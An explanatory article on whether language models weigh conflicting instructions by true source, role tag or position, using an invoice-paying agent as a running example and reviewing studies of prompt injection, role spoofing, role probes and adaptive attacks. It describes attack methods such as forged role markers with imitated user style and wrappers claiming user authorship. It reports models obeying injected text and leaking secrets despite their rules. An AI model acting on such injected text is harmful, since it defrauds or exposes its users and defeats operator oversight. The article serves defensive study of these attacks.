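# Do language models judge authority by position in the context rather than by source?

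## What gives a message authority, and how a model could know its source

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation. Companies use these models to build chat assistants. They also build agents, in which the model can call tools such as a web browser, a file reader or a payment service. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and applies permissions. The input combines text from the company that deployed the agent, the person using it, the web pages and files the agent opens, notes it saved in earlier sessions, and its own previous output. Any of this text can contain instructions, and the instructions can conflict.

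Only some of these parties are entitled to direct the agent. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text from a low-ranked source gets a model to treat it as an instruction it should follow. For example, an incoming email might contain a line telling an email assistant to forward the whole mailbox, and the assistant does so. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because everything in the input gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

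### One session, seen twice

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills, and an employee, Maya, wants it to pay a printing invoice. A person who opens the session's log sees separate blocks of text, each under its own heading.

| Source | Role in the chat format | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, meaning the firm that deployed the agent | system | A rule: ask the user before paying any bill above €500 |
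| The model, in an earlier session | user, under the words "Saved note" | Maya prefers bank transfers to card payments |
| The user, Maya | user | A request to pay this month's printing invoice |
| The model, in this session | reasoning | A plan to open the invoice and compare the amount with the limit |
| The printing company, or whoever last edited its file | tool | An invoice for €480, with a line telling the reader to pay into a new account |

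The harness flattens the session into one string according to a fixed set of formatting rules, the chat template. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The result begins with a marker that opens a message, then the word "system", the rule about €500, and a marker that closes the message. Another opening marker follows, then the word "user", the words "Saved note", the sentence about bank transfers, and a closing marker. The rest of the session follows in the same way, down to the line about the new account. The model receives all of this as a single list of a few hundred numbers, with no blocks or headings. The list and its order are the only information it receives about who wrote what.

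The *source* of a piece of text is the party or process that actually produced it. *Authority* is a message's standing to direct what the model does. A *role* is the category that the chat format assigns to a message: system, developer, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. The harness marks the role with a *role tag*, which in this example is the opening marker and the word after it. The marker is a *special token*, a reserved vocabulary item that only the software should be able to produce. If somebody types the marker's characters into an invoice, the tokenizer should turn them into several ordinary tokens. The words "Saved note" are only a *label*, ordinary text that names a source but has no technical force, so the printing company could have typed them too.

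A message's role usually matches its source, but not always. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the role field "specifies the source of each message". Yet the same document describes the user role as a catch-all for data that somebody wants to give the model, and it lets developers send messages in the assistant role that the model never wrote. Similarly, the saved note in Maya's session is in a user message, although Maya did not write it. The tool role is an even weaker guide to source, because it identifies the file reader that delivered the invoice, not whoever wrote it.

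A *cue* is any feature of the input from which a model may infer the source, such as order, formatting, writing style or a stated name. A cue is *forgeable* if an outsider can produce it. *Provenance* is a record of the source that does not depend on the text's content or appearance, such as the harness's log that a passage came from the file reader.

Authority also differs from credibility. The invoice has no authority over the agent, but the agent should probably still take the figure of €480 from it, because it is the best available evidence of what the firm owes. If the line about the new account is written as an order to pay into that account, the agent should disregard it. But the line could instead be written as a statement that the company's bank details have changed, which is a factual claim rather than a command. An agent that obeyed only Maya and the firm could still believe that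 false claim and send the money to a thief while carrying out a legitimate request. No ranking of instructions prevents this, so the agent would need some way to check bank details.

Experiments can also blur the distinction between believing a message and obeying it. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites work by Kumar and Chopra on trivia questions, in which a "verified source" note supporting a wrong answer flipped 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. The effect is large, but it concerns what the models accepted as true and doesn't show whose instructions they would follow.

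### The instruction hierarchy

The usual answer to whose instructions a model should follow is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in April 2024. It ranks system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, they argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties, and that this was a main weakness behind prompt injection and related attacks. They compared such models to an operating system that executes every instruction in kernel mode, with access to everything. Operating systems addressed that danger by introducing levels of privilege, and Wallace and colleagues wanted models to have them too.

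A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call these instructions aligned and the rest misaligned. If a developer has set up a car salesman bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. If the user tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. They also count a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation as misaligned, since it has nothing to do with selling cars. A model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be safe from prompt injection, but it would be a bad assistant. For web pages and tool results, however, they made the blunt assumption that any instruction found there was misaligned.

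*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits this work as the first response to prompt injection through training, and itself extends the ranking to five levels. OpenAI's own ranking has grown as well. The October 2025 Model Spec has six steps:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that no message can override |
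| System | Rules from OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from the developer who builds on OpenAI's models, and some defaults |
| User | Instructions from end users, and some defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages; quoted or untrusted text inside other messages |

OpenAI published a revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The ranking remains an aim rather than a description of how the models behave. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document,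 as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Under this scheme, the firm's €500 rule would go in a developer message, because only OpenAI writes system messages. Maya's request has user authority. The model's reasoning and the invoice have none, though in 2024 the model's own outputs still ranked one step above tool results. The saved note would have Maya's authority if the harness put it in a user message as plain text, but none if the harness put it there as quoted or untrusted text. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the 2026 revision adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. On that reading, the note is evidence about what Maya wants, and the agent need not treat it as an order from her.

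Authority can also pass downwards. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions in tool outputs unless an applicable higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them. If Maya had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions printed on the invoice, the line about the new account would have had her authority. The agent would still need to know that the delegation came from Maya, and would still have reason to question the account.

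Under the October 2025 text, an instruction no longer applies if a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant by changing the context. If Maya first asks for payment today and then writes that Friday would be better, the agent should wait until Friday. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject or is following up, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant and to use common sense, considering how much time has passed between messages.

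So a model can be right to follow the later of two instructions, but not if the later text ranks lower. A model that always obeyed the latest instruction would handle Maya's change of mind correctly, but it would then obey the invoice too, because that also came last. Testing the agent only on changes of mind, even a hundred of them, would not show whether it does this. Laddha and colleagues found that order largely decided the outcome in one family of models, while another family mostly followed the developer's message.

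### A correct way to read the role

The hierarchy presupposes that the model can tell which role each passage has, and a simple procedure exists for that. Starting from any token inside a message, go back to the most recent genuine opening marker and read the word directly after it. In symbols, let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens and let m be the special token that opens a message. For a token at position t,

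s(t) = the largest i ≤ t such that xᵢ = m

role(t) = the token at position s(t) + 1

For the line about the new account, the search runs back through the invoice to the opening marker and finds the word "tool". If the printing company had typed an imitation of the marker into the file, followed by the word "user", the tokenizer would have turned the imitation into ordinary tokens, none of them equal to m, and the search would have passed over them. How persuasive the invoice sounds also makes no difference, because the procedure does not depend on what the invoice says.

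Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, argue that a transformer with two layers can do this. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes its input in layers, and within each layer a token can gather information from earlier tokens through attention. In one possible construction, every token in the first layer attends to the token just before it, so the word "tool" records that it directly follows a genuine opening marker. In the second layer, every later token finds the nearest word with such a record and copies that word. Edelman and colleagues liken this to an induction head, a well-studied circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it. Commercial models have far more than two layers, so their errors are unlikely to come from a lack of capacity.

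Training will not necessarily produce a circuit just because one could exist, a point central to Edelman and colleagues' account. Several other procedures give the same answers on ordinary training conversations. A model can go by content, since short requests tend to come from users and blocks of JSON, a data format that programs exchange, tend to come from tools. This would work even without markers. A model can also use structure carelessly, taking the nearest role word that appears to start a message, whether or not a genuine marker precedes it. All of these procedures score almost perfectly on the training data, so nothing in the training signal favours the correct one. They give different answers only when someone writes tool text that resembles a user's message. Edelman and colleagues found that every model they tested relied on some mixture of the unreliable procedures, and that imitated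 markers combined with imitated style could fool all of them. The general name for this failure is *role confusion*, in which the model internally treats text as coming from the wrong role.

A model can read every role correctly and still misjudge authority, because the tag gives a role while the hierarchy ranks sources. OpenAI specifies that the application, never the model, sets the role. If the harness puts an attacker's text into a user message, a model that reads the tag correctly will give that text a user's authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats this as a security problem. Providers train models to favour privileged roles, and conversation logs in ordinary training data reinforce this, because the model in those logs disproportionately follows text in those roles. Text wrongly given a privileged role therefore gains influence that its source should not have. For authority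 to match source, the harness must assign the right role to each source, and the model must read the role only from the tag.

### Why a forgeable cue works until someone forges it

Relying on cues is not stupid. For a model that has to guess whether a passage came from the user or from a tool, Bayes' rule gives the correct use of a cue:

P(user | cue) / P(tool | cue) = [P(user) / P(tool)] × [P(cue | user) / P(cue | tool)]

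The left side is the posterior odds that the passage came from the user, after the model has seen the cue. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before the model sees the cue. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the cue appears in user text as in tool text.

Suppose an agent reads nine passages of tool text for every passage from its user, so the prior odds that a passage is from the user are 1 to 9. Short, casual requests in the first person appear in 90% of user passages and 1% of tool passages, a likelihood ratio of 90. When the agent sees such a request, the posterior odds are 90 to 9, or 10 to 1 in favour of the user, and guessing "user" is right about 91% of the time. Now suppose an attacker who controls a web page writes these requests as consistently as real users do. The likelihood ratio for this attacker's pages is 90% to 90%, or 1, so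 the cue no longer helps identify the source and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

| Tool text in question | P(cue given user) | P(cue given tool) | Ratio | Posterior odds, user to tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 10 to 1 |
| The attacker's pages | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 to 9 |
| All pages, if one in a thousand is the attacker's | 0.90 | about 0.011 | about 83 | about 9 to 1 |

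A model that learned the ratio from ordinary text still multiplies by 90 on the attacker's page, so it puts the odds at 10 to 1 when they should be 1 to 9. More training on typical traffic would not help much, because averaging over all pages only lowers the ratio from 90 to about 83 (bottom row), which still makes the cue look excellent. Out of a thousand tool pages, the model would mistake about ten ordinary ones for the user's words, and usually the attacker's single page as well. The error on the attacker's page is the most likely to do harm, but it would barely change the model's average accuracy.

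Adding more forgeable cues gives limited protection. If two cues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a passage that shows both seems very likely to be the user's. But an attacker who can copy both cues brings both ratios down to 1. If the harness wrongly gives the user tag to one tool passage in a million, a genuine role tag has a likelihood ratio of about a million. The attacker cannot reduce that ratio by writing better text and would have to find a fault in the software.

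Position doesn't quite fit this scheme. The printing company can't choose where its invoice appears in the input. But tool results come after the request that prompted them, so a model that gives more weight to later text will give more weight to tool results, even if nobody has forged anything.

### The question in exact form

If an instruction's wording stays the same, does changing its true source change what the model does, and does changing a cue to that source have a larger effect?

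F(source, cue) is the share of trials in which the model carries out the instruction. The effect of source is the difference between F(user, cue) and F(tool, cue), with the cue held fixed. The effect of the cue is the change in F when the cue is added or removed, with the source held fixed. For an instruction that a user is allowed to give and a tool is not, a model that goes by source shows a large source effect and no cue effect, while a model that goes by cues shows the reverse. Most real models probably fall somewhere in between, so the question is which effect is larger.

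An experiment that varies the source of an instruction can hold its wording fixed, but not the whole input. A model computes its reply from the tokens it receives, so it would respond the same way to identical sequences from different sources, apart from random sampling. The true source can affect behaviour only if something in the input depends on it, which in current chat formats is the genuine role tag. Experimenters therefore move an instruction from one genuine role to another while holding the cues constant, then change the cues within one role.

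Laddha and colleagues point out that, in ordinary use, a message's source sets its position, role and label all at once. A system prompt, for example, comes first, travels in the system role and reads like a policy. In one of their trials, five sources each specified a different capitalization style for the field names in a piece of data: an operator policy, a repository configuration, a user, a tool result and a saved note. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, read the configuration tool's output a second time and then used the style from the tool result, the source that the hierarchy ranks last. A single trial is not enough to determine whether position, role, label or the second reading caused this choice.

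## How tests tell a model's use of cues from knowledge of the source

Most prompt-injection benchmarks leave open the same explanations as the single trial with Qwen3-8B, however many trials they run. A typical benchmark puts the genuine task in a system or user message and a hostile instruction in a message with a lower-ranked role, then counts how often the model follows the hostile instruction. That instruction also tends to come later and usually reads like an attack, so a model that ignores it could be going by its role, its position or its resemblance to an attack.

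Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, give two possible explanations for why a model scores well on tests that use adversarial instructions. The model may tell the roles apart and respond accordingly, or it may have learned to react to certain patterns of text in any role. In the work they reviewed, developers put adversarial instructions only in user messages, in both training and testing, so a high score is consistent with either explanation. Testing with new attacks doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model can generalise from the attack patterns it has seen to similar ones.

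Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call these two abilities role perception and attack memorization. Maya's agent might ignore the invoice's line about a new account because it is in a tool message, or because a sudden change of account is a familiar fraud. One could test this by having Maya herself ask for payment into a new account. An agent that relies on role would treat the request as her instruction, while one that relies on the familiar pattern would balk. The second agent would also be vulnerable to any malicious invoice that phrased the request in an unfamiliar way.

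### Moving an instruction between roles

The swap test keeps an instruction's wording the same and changes its role. Wang and colleagues wrote system messages that gave a model a job, such as financial advice, and said when it must refuse. They paired these with user requests that called for refusal, and added a line telling the model to ignore the constraints and give the user whatever they asked for. They put this line either at the end of the system message or at the start of the user's message. In both versions it came between the constraints and the request, so its role changed but its position hardly did.

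Only the operator may lift its own constraints. A model that went by role alone should therefore refuse in the version where the user lifts them and comply in the version where the operator does. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before and after training it on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues.

| Model | Refusals, line in user message | Refusals, line in system message | Difference |
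|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before hierarchy training | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-3.5 after hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.6 points |
| A model that goes by role alone | near 100% | near 0% | near 100 points |

The role made some difference before the training and almost none afterwards. The training also added no protection on this test, because the original model already refused every request when the line came from the user.

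This is good evidence that the trained model reacted to the line's wording and gave little weight to who was entitled to write it, but the model may still have been able to tell the roles apart. It could have identified the line as the operator's and refused anyway, because its training had paired overrides with refusals or because a system message that sets limits and then cancels them looks suspect. Refusal rates were also so close to 100% that any remaining difference would be hard to detect. Wang and colleagues did the training themselves, so the result does not show how OpenAI's own hierarchy-trained models would behave.

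Another of Wang and colleagues' swaps avoids the problem of refusals. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass either for data or for an instruction. In one, the system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the right output was "Hypothetical". The researchers let only the system message give instructions, because when users may give them too, a wrong answer can mean either that the model confused the roles or that it missed the conflict.

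After training on data that contained no attacks to memorize, the model's score against one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90%. Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages, and the outputs stayed largely the same. The model had apparently learned to find whichever text resembled a task and carry it out, regardless of which message it was in. An ordinary benchmark would have missed this because it would have recorded only the 90% score.

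A swap can still change other cues along with the role, so Laddha and colleagues send the same line in its real role and as labelled user text, and test each version in both first and last position.

### Asking the model, and comparing its obedience

Another test is to ask the model who sent a passage. Edelman and colleagues give a model a conversation, pick a snippet of a few tokens that occurs in it exactly once, and ask whether the message containing it was a tool result. They compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the truth. To see which cue misleads a model, they use some conversations in which only the content is deceptive and others in which only the formatting is deceptive.

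The answers depended on how Edelman and colleagues worded the question. Text in the context can also steer a model's answers, as it can any other output. In a related test, a user quoted part of an earlier message and asked whether they had sent it. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, two open-weight models, wrongly attributed every injected passage. Edelman and colleagues then added a line to the injection telling the model to name a tool as the source of any message. Wrong attributions fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen, which would suggest that the models had become better at identifying sources, but the injections still fooled both.

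Without asking the model anything, a tester can plant a request in a tool result, have the real user make the same request, and compare how often the model carries it out. Edelman and colleagues did this in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle email, calendars and files while attackers plant instructions in what they read. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 22.0% of the injected requests, which were disguised as user messages, and 34.8% of the same requests when the user really made them, so the injections were 63% as effective as a real user. The 22.0% rate alone would overstate the model's resistance to injections, because it also failed to carry out most of the real user's requests. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 47.8% for injections and 49.8% for the real user, a ratio of 96%.

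Without the comparison, a model's general reluctance to do harmful things would look like skill at telling sources apart. Edelman and colleagues also built a set of tasks in which user requests and injected requests come from the same pool, so a model can't tell them apart by content or pass by recognising attacks. A high ratio shows that the disguise works nearly as well as the real source. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the text for the user's or recognised that it wasn't and obeyed anyway.

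### Building a role probe

Role probes are an attempt to examine what happens in a model before it obeys an instruction. They are classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token at every layer. In real conversations, text in user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on those conversations could learn to detect the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues therefore used text that belongs to no role.

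1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They wrapped every passage in each of five kinds of role tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), which gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens.
3. They evened out the positions. Many models put their reasoning inside the assistant message, ahead of the answer, so answers start later than other text. Ye and colleagues put random filler in the reasoning block and matching filler at the start of the other sequences, so that the probe could not tell roles apart by distance.
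4. They ran the sequences through the model and saved the activations for each token of the passages, leaving out the tags and the filler.
5. For each layer, they fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns weighted sums into probabilities.

For a token with activation vector h, the probe gives each role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

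Fitting sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r for each role, and the denominator sums over all roles. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its Userness, and name the scores for the other roles in the same way. A tool passage with high Userness has activations like those of neutral text inside user tags.

Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it can classify neutral text held out from training and identify the roles in real conversations, without having been trained on any conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tokens from the model's reasoning averaged 85% on the reasoning score, against 3% for the user's tokens and 5% for the assistant's. When they put such text in the wrong tags, the scores mostly followed the text's style, and they concluded that the model misperceives who is speaking.

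### What a probe score means

That conclusion assumes that the probe measures the model's belief about the source, but it may measure something weaker, such as whether the text is typical of a role. Only the tag varies in the training data, so the regression will use any feature that changes with the tag. For example, a user tag might activate a feature associated with casual requests, and a casual request inside a tool result could then activate the same feature. The model might still represent the tag accurately elsewhere in its activations, in a part to which the probe gives little weight. Checking the probe on real conversations can't rule this out, because the style matches the tag there.

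Mogford, a professional red-teamer who posted a replication on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the model acts on what the probe's score measures or whether the score only rises along with the real cause. Working with gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests, Mogford pushed the activations along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. The attacks' success rate barely changed, but it also barely changed with a direction built specifically to change compliance, so the method was too weak to show anything. A stronger method replaced the activations of a whole forged passage with those of a plainly worded version. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, and so did a random disturbance of the same size.

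Two of Mogford's observations favour the view that the probe's score indicates success without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the forged and the plain passages lay outside the directions that the probe measures, and among passages of the same style the score no longer predicted success. Mogford leaves the question open, which seems right given that the test covered one model and 16 requests.

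A co-author of the role-confusion paper replied that the probe's directions are only measurements, and that the causal argument rests on a different experiment. Ye and colleagues had planted one fixed command in web pages, inside 212 wrappers, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time where the command's Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The wrapper serves as what economists call an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. The co-author argued that any rival cause would also have to respond to real role tags, which would make it role identity or part of it. However, a wrapper could raise Userness in one way and compliance in another, for instance by making the command more prominent. Userness still predicted whether the agent obeyed after Ye and colleagues controlled for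 the role that the wrapper claimed, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

Edelman and colleagues object on more practical grounds that probes trained on single messages are inconsistent. They built more than 120 versions of such a probe for each of two models and tested the best one at detecting disguised injections. It did clearly worse than probes they had trained on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens. This may be because the role never changes partway through a single training message, as it does in every real session.

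A probe can be highly accurate without detecting what it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning perfectly, but differences in task format explained all of the separation. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) guarded against this problem in *Readable Before Actionable*. They put the same command into user messages that asked the model either to execute it or to summarize it as a note, with or without quotation marks. They then reversed the link between quotation marks and purpose from training to testing, so that a probe relying on the marks would fail. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51. So these models represent whether a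 command is to be carried out or processed as text. Both kinds of command came from the user, though, so the result concerns a text's purpose more than its source.

### Failing to recognise the source, or failing to act on it

An agent that obeys the invoice may have mistaken it for a message from Maya, or it may have known that the text came from a file and obeyed regardless. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, try to locate such failures by reading the model's written reasoning. They distinguish three kinds, which Maya's agent could show if it paid a €620 bill without asking her:

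- *Instruction identification failure:* the reasoning leaves out or misstates the firm's €500 rule.
- *Conflict resolution failure:* the reasoning mentions the rule and the invoice's demand for immediate payment, but lets the invoice win.
- *Response realization failure:* the reasoning concludes that the agent must ask Maya, and the agent pays anyway.

Conflict resolution failures include both attributing an instruction to the wrong source and identifying both sources correctly but ranking them wrongly. A count of these failures therefore can't show whether the model failed to recognize the sources or failed to obey the right one. The method also depends on the model's written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence but not as an infallible record of what the model computed.

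Their results still show that no single stage accounts for all the failures. They lengthened conversations by inserting harmless exchanges between two conflicting instructions. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly at conflict resolution when they inserted nothing, and increasingly at identification as the conversation grew. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly at realization. In one example, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing a secret code, but its answer then contained the code in a pseudocode version of its instructions.

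The case for failed recognition is strongest where an attacker imitates the user. The evidence includes Ye and colleagues' wrapper experiment and a finding by Edelman and colleagues: before they added the line about naming a tool, models misattributed part of a tool message exactly when that part was an injection that had fooled them. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, add some support from two newer open-weight models. They tested how well several internal signals separate attacks from harmless text, scoring successful and failed attacks separately. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a role probe scored 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. PIShield, a detector trained to notice that an injection is present, scored 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. Perhaps the injections that look most like attacks are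 the easiest both to detect and to resist, which would again be recognition of attacks rather than roles. But Gupta and Tembey put the outside content in the user message and measured how much it resembled system text, so the models had no tool tag to misread.

Other experiments show models failing to act on what they can recognise. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B in a system message to answer only in English, and later had the user ask for French. With one exchange in between, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. When they asked it separately whether the request broke an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), by Dong and colleagues, examines turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0% of 634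 such turns, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Dong and colleagues made the attacks succeed less often by starting the model's reasoning with a short warning whenever the probe flagged an injection, which suggests that the model had the information but wasn't using it.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied open conflicts between system and user messages, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, although it could satisfy either demand alone at least 94% of the time. A probe on the activations just before the reply predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side made which demand. Adding a suitable direction to the activations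 raised the rate at which the model followed the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that Zeng's *Who is in charge?* (2025) had tried something similar with directions built from social cues, but these did not reliably change which side won.

However, this probe predicts which demand will win, not who sent each one. A model about to write prose must carry some trace of that in its activations, whether or not it has identified the system message. A more informative test is the same study's control condition, in which Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both demands in a single user message. They compared how often the same demand won there and when it was in the system message. A model that does not distinguish roles should show no difference. Llama-3.1-8B followed the demand 29 points less often when it came from the system, so it apparently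 registered the roles and favoured the user. Splitting one message into two changes more than the role, but the other models' results fit this interpretation. Gemma-4-31B followed the system's demand 45 points more often than in the control, while Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no separate system role, showed a difference of only 2 points.

Yu and colleagues show that a model can represent a distinction at layers where the representation does not yet affect its behaviour. They took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied from one to the other only the component of the activations along their direction for separating instructions from data. At layers 8 to 16 this never changed the model's choice of tool, although their probes could already detect the distinction there. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82 to 98% of cases. The requests differed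 in the tool they needed, not in authority, so the result is evidence about where a signal can affect behaviour and only indirect evidence about whom the model obeys.

The two sides of this dispute have mostly studied different conflicts. Ye and Edelman examined text that pretends to come from someone else, and there the evidence favours the explanation that models mistake its source. Balp-Straffon and Kariyappa examined conflicts without such disguise, and their models often failed even though the information they needed was available. A model can have both weaknesses, and recognising roles better would not by itself make Llama-3.1-8B follow its system messages.

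### Attackers who adapt

All these measurements also depend on how hard the attacker tries. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker sees how the model or its defence responds and revises the attack. A model or defence that relies on a forgeable cue can keep doing well on a static test if none of its attacks forge that cue, but an adaptive attacker looks for a way to forge it.

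*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Ye and colleagues cite, reports that human red-teamers and adaptive attacks often reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. More recent tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. When Kariyappa and Suh had GPT-5.3 monitor itself for violations of the hierarchy, its violations fell by 86% under static attacks but by only 45% under adaptive ones.

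Rewording an attack, even without feedback, can expose a weak test. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a model ignored ten kinds of overt injection every time, but leaked the same secret in up to 100% of trials when the request read like part of the task specification. The leak rate averaged 52% across the rewordings and varied widely. The reworded requests did not claim to come from the user, so the jump in leaks shows that the model had relied on recognising attacks, but not that it mistook who was speaking. Across six models, the size of the jump did not correlate with how well the model initially resisted injections.

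## Order and recency among conflicting instructions

To separate the effects of position, role and label, Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of every instruction fixed and varied only how it reached the model. They ran 14 open-weight models from three families: five sizes of Qwen 3, seven of Qwen 3.5, and gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They ran each Qwen model with and without written reasoning, but gpt-oss always reasons, so there were 26 configurations. They scored the 1,887,356 replies with code rather than a language model.

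Each of the 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that cannot all be followed in one reply. The instructions concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format an answer, in what order to take three steps, or whether to refuse an action. The researchers tried to make every option equally reasonable, because otherwise a model that picked the most sensible option could seem to be following whichever source had suggested it. One file task, for example, offers five scratch folders with meaningless names.

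### One trial in detail

The trial with five capitalization styles comes from this collection. The task was to write a piece of data for an accounts service, and the input gave these instructions for its field names:

| Place in the input | Role | Label | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Operator policy | camelCase |
| 2 | system, same message | Repository configuration | PascalCase |
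| 3 | user | none | kebab-case |
| 4 | tool | Returned by the configuration tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE |
| 5 | user | Task | none |
| 6 | user | Saved note from an earlier session | snake_case |

A model that followed the instruction hierarchy would take its style from the system message, while one that followed the latest text would take it from the saved note. Qwen3-8B used the configuration tool's style, but it had called the tool a second time before replying. The harness answers a repeated call with the same text, so the tool's instruction was also the last one in the input. The model's choice therefore fits a preference for tool results and a preference for recent text equally well.

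Laddha and colleagues separated such explanations by sending the models many arrangements of the same material. Every source gave every option about equally often, so no source gained from an attractive option. The system message always came first, while the user's line, the tool result and the saved note appeared in every order. The researchers also sent each instruction without a rival to see how often the models followed it. They call a reply decided if it followed an instruction that exactly one source had given. The percentages below are shares of decided replies unless otherwise stated.

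### One message or two

Laddha and colleagues varied the placement of a user's line and a conflicting saved note without changing their wording or role. They put both, in the user role, either inside the message that contained the task or in two separate messages before it. When the lines shared a message, the first one won 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. In separate messages, the first line won 23 to 63% of the time. For Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the figure dropped from 85% to 26%.

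So these models don't simply favour whatever they read last. They may treat a new message as a new turn in a conversation, where people often revise what they said, and a second line in the same message as part of one request, though the study doesn't test this. The same pattern appears in the system message, where the operator's and the repository's lines always appear together and the second line won only 11 to 36% of the time. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message could therefore give the opposite result from an agent session in which they arrive in separate messages.

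The order of instructions can affect how well models follow them even when the instructions don't conflict. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave models requests with seven compatible constraints, such as a length limit and a required keyword, and changed only the order of the constraints. Most models did better when the hardest constraints came first. Llama-3-8B satisfied 53% of the constraints when the easiest came first and 61% when the hardest came first. When the user added the constraints one message at a time, putting the hardest first raised the score by about 25 percentage points for both Llama 3 models. No constraint had more authority than another, so part of any order effect may reflect how well a model keeps track of its instructions, regardless of who wrote them.

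### Order against source in three families

When conflicting lines came in separate messages, the three families behaved quite differently:

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later of two lines wins (user, tool result or saved note, in both orders) | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| The user's line beats the tool result (both orders combined) | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |
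| The operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |

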